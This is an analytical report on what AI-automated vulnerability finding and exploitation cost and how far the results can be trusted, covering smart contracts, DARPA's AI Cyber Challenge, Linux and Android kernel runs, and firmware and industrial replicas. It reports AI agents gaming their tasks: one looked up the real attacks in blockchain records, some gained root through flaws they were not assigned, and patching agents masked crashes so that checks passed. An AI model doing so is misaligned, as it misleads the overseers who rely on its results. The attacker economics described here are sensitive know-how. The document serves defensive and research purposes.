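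A1 exploited 17 of 27 past incidents (63%) from VERITE, a benchmark of profitable flaws. ItyFuzz, a fuzzer for smart contracts, exploited 10. VERITE's own fuzzer exploited all 27, but the comparison is unfair to A1 because the benchmark consists of that fuzzer's successes. The 63% is generous to A1, however, because an incident counts if any of twelve runs succeeded, two by each of six models. Four of the 17 exploits made almost no money, although Gervais and Zhou confirmed by hand that they involved the right flaw.

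An o3-pro run cost $3.59 on average, or about $6.60 per success. With o3, a cheaper model that succeeded in 43% of runs, a success cost about 80 cents. These figures apply to contracts that attackers had already exploited. An attacker looking for new targets must also pay to scan all the contracts that have no exploitable flaw.

Gervais and Zhou estimate when that would pay. Let ρ be the share of contracts that are exploitable, V the money an exploit yields, and c the cost of a scan. If an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find a flaw first, then

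attacker's expected profit per scan = ρV/2 − c

With ρ = 0.1% and c = $3, the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000. A defender who receives a 10% bounty breaks even at $60,000.

The $6,000 threshold looks too low, because the formula assumes that every scan of an exploitable contract produces an exploit. With o3-pro's actual success rate and average cost, the threshold is about $13,000. The tenfold gap remains, but it comes entirely from the size of the bounty, so it applies to independent bug hunters and not to a contract's owner. An owner could lose the full amount and therefore has as much reason as an attacker to pay for a scan.

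In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited. They also tested the economics by running agents on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. To pass, an exploit had to gain at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's main currency, which ruled out trivial trading profits. GPT-5 found two unknown flaws, a rate of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou had assumed. Each scan cost $1.22, so the full set cost $3,476, or $1,738 per vulnerable contract. The two exploits yielded $3,694 in simulation, a profit of $218. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

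### Newer results with the same test

Later models do better. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave Mythos Preview eight attempts at each of 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since January. It exploited all 12, stealing $35 million in simulation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that EVMbench's grading also relies on changes in the blockchain's state, such as account balances.

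*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores each exploit by the share of the original attacker's profit that it recovers, up to 100%. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7% over 200 incidents at $2.39 each, although it was told which function was faulty. Unlike A1's pass-or-fail test, this score distinguishes an agent that drains a contract from one that takes a few coins.

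A profit test can correctly identify a working exploit but give a misleading picture of the agent that wrote it. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes an experiment on 20 past incidents of price manipulation, in which an attacker distorts the price a contract relies on. An agent built on GPT-5.4 made a profit in 10 of them. The researchers then discovered that it had looked up the real attacks in later blockchain records and used them as a guide. After they cut off that access, it made a profit in 2.

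With guidance distilled from the same 20 incidents, the agent succeeded in 14. In every failure, it identified the flaw but couldn't turn it into a profit. On EVMbench, finding the flaw was the harder part, and hints about its location raised exploit success from 63% to 96%. Differences between the flaws probably explain much of the contrast, since price manipulation requires a sequence of correctly sized trades.

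The profit required for success also affected whether the agent kept going. When the threshold was $10,000, the agent often estimated that it could not make that much and stopped, even on incidents where the real attacker had taken more than $1 million. When the researchers lowered the threshold to $100, it continued with the same strategies and succeeded more often.

### The WordPress plugin pipeline

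Ordinary websites rarely offer a test as clear as profit, so pipelines for them still need people. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes a pipeline that researchers from the security firms TrendAI and CHT Security built in three days to find flaws in plugins, which are add-ons for the website software WordPress. An AI agent reads a plugin's code and suggests possible flaws, the system installs the plugin in a fresh container, and an agent tries to confirm each flaw through a real browser.

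In 72 hours of scanning, the pipeline found more than 300 critical, previously unknown vulnerabilities. It used about 222 million tokens, and Steven Yu, one of the researchers, puts the cost at about $20 per vulnerability. The browser test removed more than 80% of the false positives, but the share of remaining reports that were real also depends on how many false positives there were before the test. If there were five for every real vulnerability, up to half of the reports that passed could still have been false.

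The researchers therefore checked every finding by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes each. For 300 findings, that is 150 to 300 hours, at least twice as long as the scan. At $100 an hour, the checking would cost $50 to $100 per finding, several times the price of the tokens. An attacker could skip much of this checking by trying the exploits on their own copy of WordPress and keeping those that gave them what they wanted.

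The agent got stuck on some flaws because the test environment lacked something it needed, such as a payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. Others required a person to decide whether a feature was intentional. Yu expects the second problem to persist even with more training data.

Yu also warns that the $20 figure depends heavily on code quality. Volunteers without a security budget maintain many of the plugins, and better-protected software may cost far more to break. One later case suggests the difference can be smaller than expected. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the firm used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress's core code that let outsiders run code without logging in, the first such flaw in almost a decade. The search took about ten hours and used $25 of computing, though that is the price of one successful search, not an average.

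## What competitions and industry pipelines yield, and at what cost

A complete system has to choose where to look for vulnerabilities, test its candidates, recognise duplicates and report what it found. DARPA has held two contests between systems that do this without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems attacked compiled programs on DECREE, a small operating system made for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects and gave the teams large language models.

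### The AI Cyber Challenge final

Forty-two teams entered the contest and seven reached the final in August 2025. The systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers and members of three finalist teams later analysed the results in *SoK*.

The organisers had planted 63 flaws in projects such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, 40 of them in C code and 23 in Java. Most were handmade imitations of past flaws, so that a model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data. For 30 of the flaws, the organisers told the system which recent code change contained the flaw, while for the other 33 it had to search the whole project.

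A PoV had to work through one of the project's harnesses and earned at most two points, while a patch earned up to six. A team could gain up to seven more by correctly linking its reports about the same flaw, or lose as many by linking them wrongly. The points for a PoV or patch fell from full value to half over the time allowed.

The rules also reduced a team's score on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% of the points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. Teams could therefore guess a good deal and lose few points, but Theori, a security company, guessed too much. About 62% of its PoVs and 32% of its patches were correct, and the penalty dropped it from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won easily.

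Correct duplicates carried no accuracy penalty, so every team submitted its proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) as soon as it had them. One team's system partly broke down and then produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. That team finished last with 9.6 points, compared with the winner's 392.8.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. These totals combine all the teams' results, so they overstate what any one system could do.

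Some early reports give the result as 54 out of 70, or 77%, because DARPA's first announcement listed 70 planted flaws. The competition's administrator later reviewed the list and corrected the number to 63. The announcement still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80%.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which 12 were in Java projects and six in C. *SoK* reports 25 across ten projects, with patches for 12. The higher number may include flaws the organisers confirmed after the announcement, since disclosure to the projects began only after the final.

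### What fuzzing and language models each contributed

*SoK* ran ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws after the contest to see how many needed a language model. It gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the experiment three times. Fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a strict format.

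The teams found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Together with DARPA's total of 54, this implies that the teams missed two flaws fuzzing alone could find.

*SoK* mainly credits language models for the 22. Three teams used little more than basic fuzzing and models to find flaws, and each solved several that fuzzing had missed. This evidence is indirect, because nobody reran the teams' systems without the models. Fuzzing might also have found some of the missed flaws with a longer run or a better set of starting files.

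Models probably helped partly because some of the flaws could be reached only through compressed or encoded input. If a fuzzer changes a few bytes of a compressed file, the program usually can't decompress the result and rejects it. A model can read the code, work out what the uncompressed data should look like, and write a short script that builds and compresses it. Every team that used models to generate inputs had them write scripts like this instead of the inputs themselves.

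Fifteen of the 22 were also in challenges where the system could read the code change containing the flaw. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the system reaches a flaw in a known area than of how well it searches a large project from scratch.

The models still failed when inputs required longer chains of transformations. No team triggered a curl flaw that required input encrypted with AES and encoded in Base64, apparently because small errors accumulated across the steps. In the PDF library PDFBox, one easily triggered timeout kept stopping the fuzzers before they could reach other flaws.

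Many other failures had little to do with finding flaws. Wireshark's compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems. A flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tested each input only once and threw away valid PoVs. Other systems treated five separate overflows in one function as duplicates because the crashes looked similar.

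*SoK* concludes that a system reliably applying standard fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. The contest is therefore a good measure of how many working candidates a pipeline can lose, but not of how capable the models were.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compares it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because a bounty pays for a flaw someone has found, while a task could contain several flaws or none, and seven teams were looking for the same ones. If all seven had spent their full budgets, the total would have been $945,000, or $17,500 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. No team spent its full budget, so the real cost per flaw was lower, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

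### Anthropic's searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Anthropic's pipeline is much simpler than the contest systems. Carlini and colleagues put a project in an isolated container, asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in it, and let the model work. They ran hundreds of copies and assigned each one a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the search began with the highest-rated files.

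A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine, along with several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about forty, each finding cost less than $500 on average. The crash flaw was the most serious finding, so the runs did not produce a way to take control of an OpenBSD machine.

The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because finding a flaw that serious meant paying for all 1,000 runs.

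Each agent in the thousand runs had its own file, however, so the runs were not repeated attempts at one task. The agent with the right file may have had a good chance of success, while most of the others had none. Most of the money went to finding where to look. Once a patch reveals the location, an attacker targeting computers that haven't installed it doesn't have to pay for that search, and $50 may become a more realistic price for working out the flaw.

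The same method found the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg and several other important ones after several hundred runs, for roughly $10,000. By April 2026, FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities. Many others were still going through disclosure, so dividing $10,000 by three would overstate the cost per flaw. The estimate depends heavily on the date of the count.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

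Anthropic had also scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, several thousand times that spring. Mythos Preview could not build a working remote attack, but in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer (root access). Seven months after Anthropic published those results, OpenAI reported almost a thousand flaws that could each lead to root access.

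OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes one run of an automated pipeline using a model the company had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* gives the results of each stage.

The first group of agents looked for security-relevant code that a user with few privileges could reach, which narrowed the search to about 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, adds that this left 5,034 separate targets. A second group read the selected code and produced 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 in about 30 hours.

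The next agents tried to write exploits for the most promising flaws on machines running a common Linux distribution with its normal protections. They produced 1,169 working root exploits, plus 291 that leaked information. Many of the root exploits used the same flaws, and grouping them left 948 distinct ones. The whole run cost $1,213,430 in model use.

The table divides this total by the number of candidates that survived each stage.

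| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage | Total cost divided by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by reading code | 2,308 | | $526 |
| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 75% | $704 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 68% | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with a root exploit | 948 | 81% | $1,280 |

The same run therefore cost either $526 or $1,280 per finding, depending on what counts as a finding. OpenAI used the stricter count.

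The model wasn't necessarily wrong about the 584 leads outside the 75%. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* calls them false positives, but TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that only 3% of them came from mistakes in the model's analysis, which would be about 18. Some of the others may be real flaws that need hardware or timing that the virtual machines did not provide.

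OpenAI's agents exploited nearly all the flaws that appeared exploitable. According to Punto Informatico, 1,238 of the 1,724 reproduced flaws appeared able to give root access, and another 313 could leak information. The agents wrote working exploits for about 94% of the first group and 93% of the second. These rates are far higher than Mythos Preview's in April, when only about one in sixty of its crashes in open-source projects led to control of execution. But the two tests used different models and targets, and OpenAI's agents had already discarded the unpromising flaws.

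### Exploits that used the wrong flaw

In an earlier run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of these exploits had gained root access through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent had been told to exploit. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

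The 20 exploits worked, so the error would not matter to an attacker, as with the similar errors on ExploitGym and CyberGym. But it could affect both OpenAI's count of exploitable flaws and its repairs. If five agents with difficult assignments all found the same easy way in, the pipeline could record five exploitable flaws when it had shown only one. Patching the assigned flaw would also leave open the one the agent had used, and everybody might believe that the problem was fixed.

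The final figure of 948 therefore depends on the new check as well as on the test for root access. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, which gives them a second chance to catch mistakes, but the coverage of the run doesn't include an error rate for the check.

### How far the price can be trusted

OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and TechRadar says the report reads like "guerilla marketing". But the results have some outside support. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, ten days after the start, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, and a further 299 were under public discussion. If these groups don't overlap, other people already knew about 403 of the 948 flaws (43%), so it is unlikely that many of the findings were imaginary.

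It also raises the cost per flaw for anyone who wanted only flaws that were still secret. Dividing the cost of the run by the other 545 flaws gives about $2,230 each.

The price per exploit has fallen quickly. In July 2026, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO, or about $3,090 each. At that price, October's budget would have bought 393 exploits instead of 948, and probably fewer, because the easiest flaws are found first. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) adds that Linux had received three more months of security fixes by October. Changes to the pipeline may explain some of the improvement, but the new model seems likely to account for much of it.

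OpenAI also tested the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for exploits against a Linux kernel with extra protections and fewer features exposed to attack. The run took 112 hours and cost $32,936. It yielded 21 root exploits, at about $1,570 each, and 25 information leaks.

The extra protections seem to have reduced the number of exploitable flaws far more than they raised the cost of each one, perhaps because removing features also leaves less code to search. This is tentative, since OpenAI spent much less on the hardened kernel and a larger search might have found more. Still, 21 exploits is a lot for one run, given that kernelCTF had accepted 26 of this type from everyone else in 2026.

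OpenAI estimates that the 948 exploits from the main run would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. It valued each exploit at $20,000 for the low figure and $70,000 for the high one, the amounts that the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN have paid for one such exploit. These totals are a poor guide to what anyone could earn, because contests pay those prices when working exploits are scarce and would not buy hundreds at the same rate. The estimate of about $1.5 million for 21 exploits against the hardened kernel has the same problem to a lesser degree.

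### Where the work goes once testing is cheap

The OpenAI team had more than two thousand leads after half a day of the kernel run. It writes that the difficulty was "not discovery". The team had to work out which leads were real, how serious they were and which the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) should see first. Machines did most of the sorting, but people reviewed each exploit, patch and severity rating before anything went to the maintainers.

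OpenAI's other security products have a similar division of labour. *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that reads a project's code and writes a threat model, a description of what needs protecting and from whom. It then looks for vulnerabilities without using fuzzing, tries to trigger them in an isolated environment, and has the coding tool Codex write a patch. A person reviews the patch before it becomes a proposed change to the project.

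Setting up the tests is getting faster too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, about a programme to secure widely used open-source software, reports that Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in under a day. They estimate that the work would take at least several weeks by hand. The engineers chose the objectives and refined the instructions, while the model used coverage results to decide where to expand and which candidates to discard.

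Rating severity may be the easiest of the remaining jobs to automate. Anthropic hired security professionals to check its reports. Across 198 cases, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. These figures may overstate the model's skill, because Anthropic sent the reviewers mainly the flaws it considered most serious. If nearly every report deserves a high rating, a model can often agree with the reviewers without being good at telling serious flaws from minor ones.

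Disclosure is harder to speed up because it takes the time of maintainers, who did not ask for the reports. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. This was partly because Anthropic had a person validate every report before sending it, to avoid flooding the maintainers. The company says it may eventually have to relax this requirement.

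Good automatic testing removes false reports, but maintainers still have to read the true ones. According to a summary on daily.dev, the Linux kernel's private security mailing list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and most of the AI-generated ones were no longer noise. TechSpot reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the list had become almost unmanageable.

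OpenAI has started to treat patching as its main problem. In June 2026, it presented *Daybreak* (OpenAI, 2026) as a move beyond finding vulnerabilities and towards automating their repair. In a statement quoted by DIGIT, the company said that "the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities". OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells security products, but Anthropic's backlog also supports it. Engineers in Patch the Planet validate findings and help write patches and tests to reduce the work left to maintainers (The Hacker News, 2026).

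For the kernel run, OpenAI sent hundreds of reports with proposed patches, starting with the most serious flaws at the Linux community's request. The maintainers still had to decide whether to accept the patches. Sometimes it is simpler for them to remove the code. Earlier in 2026, they removed a batch of old drivers and the entire subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete type of telephone connection, which together had contained dozens of recorded flaws.

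### Why patches are harder to test than exploits

An automatic test for a patch rebuilds the program, checks that the PoV no longer crashes it, and runs the project's own tests, but a patch can pass all three steps and still be wrong.

*SoK* measured how often this happens by giving two fairly simple AI agents a working PoV and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but experts rejected 20 of those patches (38%). The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and experts rejected 26 (46%). Among the best contest systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong.

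Some of the bad patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. When a flaw sent a program into an endless loop, agents often added an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which the project's tests didn't check. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program leaked it.

More attempts would not solve this problem, because the agent stops at the first patch that passes, even if the patch is wrong. Systems that produced more accurate patches tended to test each patch against several different PoVs, fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes, or ask a model to criticise the result. These checks catch some errors, but none can show that the program still does everything its users want.

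In this experiment, checking the patches cost far more than generating them. Claude Code used $119.53 of model time to produce the patches, and reviewing them took a person-week. Assuming a 40-hour week at $100 an hour, the review cost $4,000. Each of the 33 good patches therefore cost about $125, including less than $4 for the model.

### What a "cost per finding" includes

The published prices for finding flaws cover different things, so ranking pipelines by price would be a poor guide to which is best.

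| Search | Price | What the price buys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | $152 | One competition task, which may contain no flaw | Building the systems, the harnesses and the organisers' checks |
| Anthropic on OpenBSD | Under $500, if there were about forty findings | One finding, usually less serious than the old crash | Expert validation, disclosure and repair |
| OpenAI on Linux | $1,280 | One distinct flaw with a root exploit and a proposed patch | Building the pipeline, expert review and maintainers' time |
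| OpenAI on hardened Linux | $1,570 | One root exploit | The same, plus any work needed to get the exploit accepted |

The WordPress pipeline's $20 per vulnerability had a similar gap, since checking by hand probably cost several times as much as the model.

For OpenAI's Linux run, human labour at $100 an hour would cost more than the model if reviewers and maintainers together spent more than about 13 hours on each flaw. The company doesn't say how many hours its own review took. Thirteen hours is plausible for a difficult kernel flaw but seems high for a simple one with a good patch attached. Infobae reports that OpenAI considers its costs an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. That applies to the cost of the model, and there is less reason to expect the cost of maintainers' time to fall as fast.

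Attackers can skip much of this labour, including writing a patch, agreeing on a severity rating and persuading a maintainer to read a report. They can also stop after the first exploit that works. An attacker with the same model and pipeline would therefore probably pay less than $1,280 on average for a Linux root exploit.

On the other hand, an attacker's exploit loses value when somebody else finds the same flaw, as seems to have happened with 43% of OpenAI's findings within days. The exploit keeps some value even after a fix is released, because the fix protects only the computers that install it. OpenAI advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date system can get root access.

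## Targets that cannot be copied

OpenAI's agents could test exploits on Linux in bulk because anyone can start as many copies of Linux as they like. Testing on a replica, a copy of the target that the tester runs, is informative only if the replica matches the real target in everything the exploit depends on.

An attacker may have a contacts file that makes their own copy of the address-book program print 24 stray bytes, but the file may still fail against a particular company. The company may have installed a repaired version or switched off contact imports. Its server may have a different processor, on which the program arranges its memory differently. The stray bytes include a password only if the company's data placed one in that part of memory. The company's network may block outsiders from delivering the file, or a mail filter may delete it.

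Public vulnerability databases list the affected versions but rarely the settings a flaw needs. In *Inferring 1-Minimal Trigger Configurations for Assessing Linux Kernel CVE Triggerability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for those settings in the Linux kernel, which manufacturers build with different features for different machines. For 32 known flaws, they removed build options until only the necessary ones remained. A flaw needed 1.63 specific options on average, and it no longer triggered if any of them was off. According to *KernJC* (2024), many kernel exploits also rely on optional features unrelated to the flaw, so an exploit can fail on a replica that reproduces the flaw.

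Defences can matter just as much. In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) ran a public exploit for sudo, a program that lets Linux users act as administrator, against one flawed version. The exploit worked in all 50 trials with memory randomisation off and failed in all 100 with Ubuntu's default protections on, though a better exploit for the same flaw might cope with randomisation. They also tested an exploit for a flaw in the Apache web server that lets outsiders run commands. It worked every time, whatever the memory protections, because it doesn't depend on where anything sits in memory.

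### Transfer probability

The chance that an exploit proven on a replica also works on the real target is its transfer probability, r. If an attacker makes up to k independent attempts on the replica, each with chance p, and uses one successful exploit on the target, the chance of success is

r × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

With p = 1% and r = 30%, 300 attempts give the attacker a 28.5% chance of success. Tripling the attempts to 900 raises the chance to only 30%, and no number of further attempts can raise it above that.

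The attacker could instead try several different exploits on the target. If each has r = 30% and they fail for unrelated reasons, at least one of ten works 97% of the time. If all ten work or fail together because of one unknown setting, the chance stays at 30%.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Let b be the chance that something about the target blocks every exploit, and q the chance that each one works otherwise. The chance of success with n exploits is then

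(1 − b) × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

With b = 40% and q = 50%, a single exploit still has a 30% chance, but ten have only a 60% chance. After three failures, the chance that something is blocking them all has risen from 40% to 84%, and a fourth exploit has about an 8% chance of working. (Failures on a live system may also raise alarms, which the next section covers.)

Sammartino and Pasquini found both kinds of failure. On a small test program with partial protections, an exploit that relied partly on guessing worked in 20% of trials. At that rate, ten fresh trials would have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. With full protections, the exploit for the same flaw failed in all 100 trials, so there is little reason to expect more trials to help.

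*SyzHarness* (2026) gives another example of failures with a shared cause. It describes a system that tries to trigger Linux kernel bugs given only the patches that fix them. In one test, the system failed on 35 of 64 patches. The researchers examined ten of the failures and found that in eight, the test kernel lacked a necessary component, such as support for a particular AMD graphics chip, so more attempts on that kernel would not have triggered the bug.

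### From virtual phones to real ones

The closest thing to a measurement of r comes from Android phones. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) built a pipeline that takes published Linux kernel fixes and looks for Android versions that lack them. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol tries to trigger each flaw from an ordinary app on a virtual phone, then to write an exploit that takes full control of the phone.

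A language model first reviewed 612 flaws and classified 152 as probably reachable from an ordinary app. The agent triggered only 38 of these on the virtual phones. Permissions blocked more than 60% of the other 114, and disabled kernel settings blocked roughly 20%, although the model's review was supposed to exclude flaws blocked for either reason. The agent turned 17 of the 38 into working exploits, at an average cost of $1,692 each, including the cost of all the failures.

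Shehada and Qian then had the agent adapt the exploits to other targets. It adapted all 17 to a newer build of the same kernel branch, at a median cost of about $12, and to a neighbouring branch, at a median cost of about $33. On real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, it succeeded in 12 of 14 trials, which covered nine of the flaws.

The 86% only approximates r, because the agent had access to the phone and could rework the exploit for it. Even a newer build of the same branch could require new memory addresses, so some of these exploits would probably have failed if an attacker had used them unchanged. The figure better reflects what an attacker can do after buying the same model of phone and installing the same software.

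A successful trial doesn't mean the exploit is dependable. One exploit passed on both the Pixel 9 and the Pixel 10 but had worked in only one of ten repeat trials on the virtual phone.

Both failures on real phones involved the same flaw, whose exploit depends on precise timing. The exploit worked on the Pixel 10 but failed on the Pixel 9 under two versions of Android. Counting these as two independent failures would overstate how much they show about the other exploits.

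Shehada and Qian tested only nine flaws on real phones because a person had to reinstall each phone's software and help it recover, whereas virtual phones reset automatically. Real phones replicate a target more faithfully than virtual ones but allow fewer attempts.

### Which targets are easiest to copy

The table ranks six kinds of target from easiest to hardest for an outsider to copy.

| Target | What an outsider can copy | What often stays unknown |
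|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | The program, its source code and its standard settings | The owner's changes |
| Closed software on general sale | The compiled program | The source code and the owner's settings |
| Device firmware | The device, by buying one, or sometimes an emulation | The owner's settings |
| Private cloud service | Its public components | The operator's own code, data and defences |
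| A particular firm's network | The standard products it uses | How they connect, who has access, and what watches them |
| Industrial control equipment | Individual controllers | The plant, its settings and its physical behaviour |

The table's order is rough. For example, anyone with enough money can buy an industrial controller, so it is easier to copy than a private cloud service. Industrial equipment still comes last because the result of an attack often depends on the machinery the controller runs. Smart contracts would come above everything in the table because the blockchain makes their code and data public.

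Google's kernelCTF programme shows how complete a copy of open-source software can be. It supplies the exact kernel image, source code version and build settings, which is why Wang and colleagues took some of ExploitGym's targets from it.

An attacker who buys closed-source software gets the same compiled program as the victim. They can run it as often as they like, but without the source code they can't build it with the usual sanitizers, so they have a less reliable way to detect memory errors.

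### Emulating device firmware

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a router or camera. Manufacturers often let anyone download it, so a tester can try to run it on an ordinary computer that imitates the device. In January 2026, Heelan predicted that an agent could use firmware to produce working exploits for a huge number of such devices with less than a week of work. Heelan was confident about this but had not tested it.

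Recent results on how many devices a tester can emulate are mixed. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used AI agents to recover the startup files, stored settings and network connections that firmware expects. This got a web service to respond on 52% of 10,033 firmware images, compared with 25% for FirmAE, an older tool. On a smaller collection closely matched to FirmAE's design, the rates were 82% for FirmPilot and 79% for FirmAE, so results on a familiar benchmark can greatly overstate how well emulation works in general.

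Of all the images, 26% failed while running, 17% failed because the system couldn't unpack or register them, and 5% failed because of their processor type. A response from the web service is a weak test of success, because even a login page or a redirect counts. The agents sometimes inferred missing settings to start a service, which is useful for finding flaws, but a customer's device may have different settings or keep that service switched off.

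*FirmCure* (2026) describes a similar system that replaces the device's kernel with an approximate match. That may be good enough for testing a web page but not a kernel exploit. Two router images did not become fully usable within the 45-minute limit, and the agent spent most of that time repeating steps without making progress.

Microcontrollers, the small chips in many sensors and appliances, are harder still. A 2026 survey of their firmware, also titled *SoK* but separate from the one on the AI Cyber Challenge, tested existing tools on 4,571 samples. At least one tool could fuzz 34.5% of them. Even on those, the inputs reached only about 10% of the code on average, and the tools reported many false crashes. Exploits developed on a poor replica are therefore less likely to work on the real device, and the replica's oracle accepts more candidates that never worked.

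Few studies compare an emulated flaw with the same flaw on the device. *Firmware Re-hosting Through Static Binary-level Porting* (2021) did so and found that the execution paths overlapped completely. This is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one firmware sample, and the researchers found it hard to collect such data from real industrial controllers.

Someone interested in one model of router can avoid most of these failures by buying the router, so the failure rates matter more to someone who wants to test thousands of models cheaply.

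### Cloud services, networks and factories

The owner of a private system can copy it far better than an attacker can. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes how an organisation could take snapshots of its cloud system and run them in isolation to investigate an attack and test its own response. An outsider would usually have to break in to get those snapshots. The owner can also plant the secrets that some tests need. Cheap testing therefore favours the defenders of private systems if they pay for it.

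Researchers usually study attacks on company networks by building an imitation network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one that takes 32 steps to compromise, and an imitation industrial control system that takes seven. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps on the company network with a budget of 10 million tokens. The most recent models tested averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on the industrial system. These results run to February 2026, so current models would probably do better. The tests measure how well an agent attacks an unfamiliar network, a skill that is useful when no replica of the target exists, but they don't show whether an attack rehearsed on an imitation would work on a real company.

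Physical replicas of industrial systems are the most realistic, but they are expensive, and some attacks could permanently damage them. Software simulations are cheaper and safer, but according to *Towards Flexible Security Testing of OT Devices* (2020), a simulated controller doesn't reflect the vulnerabilities of a real one, because it has only the behaviour its programmers gave it.

*CoFacS* (Lenz, Schachtschneider et al., 2025) simulated a complete production line, and the simulation deviated from its physical reference by at most 0.11%. The reference was a table-sized model factory that moves small coloured cylinders around, so the result shows that software can closely imitate a known, simple process. An attacker targeting a real factory would first have to find out what the process is.

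Much better replicas exist, but governments control some of them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs one set for the US cybersecurity agency. According to Anthropic, researchers there used Claude to recreate attacks on a high-fidelity simulation of a water treatment plant. PNNL (2026) reports that preparing defences against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours with its tool and would normally take weeks. Tina Ellis, a PNNL analyst who trained on such models, expected the attackers' techniques to carry over to the laboratory's own network even though the infrastructure would differ (PNNL, 2024). This is plausible for general techniques, but an exploit that depends on one controller's settings needs a replica that matches the target much more closely.

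### Building a twin before acting

*Automation-Exploit* (Andreucci and Castiglione, 2026) describes an AI system meant to build a replica of its target during an attack. If the system obtains a copy of the vulnerable program from the target, it runs the program in an isolated "digital twin" and checks that the twin and the target respond alike to a set of probes. It then develops the exploit on the twin, restarting the twin after each crash, and uses the finished exploit once on the real target.

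They tested the system in eight scenarios and report that it compromised the target in all of them, in between 91 and 171 minutes. Six of the targets were public training machines and two were made for the study. Only three scenarios involved memory errors and used a twin:

| Target | Runs | Crashes on the twin |
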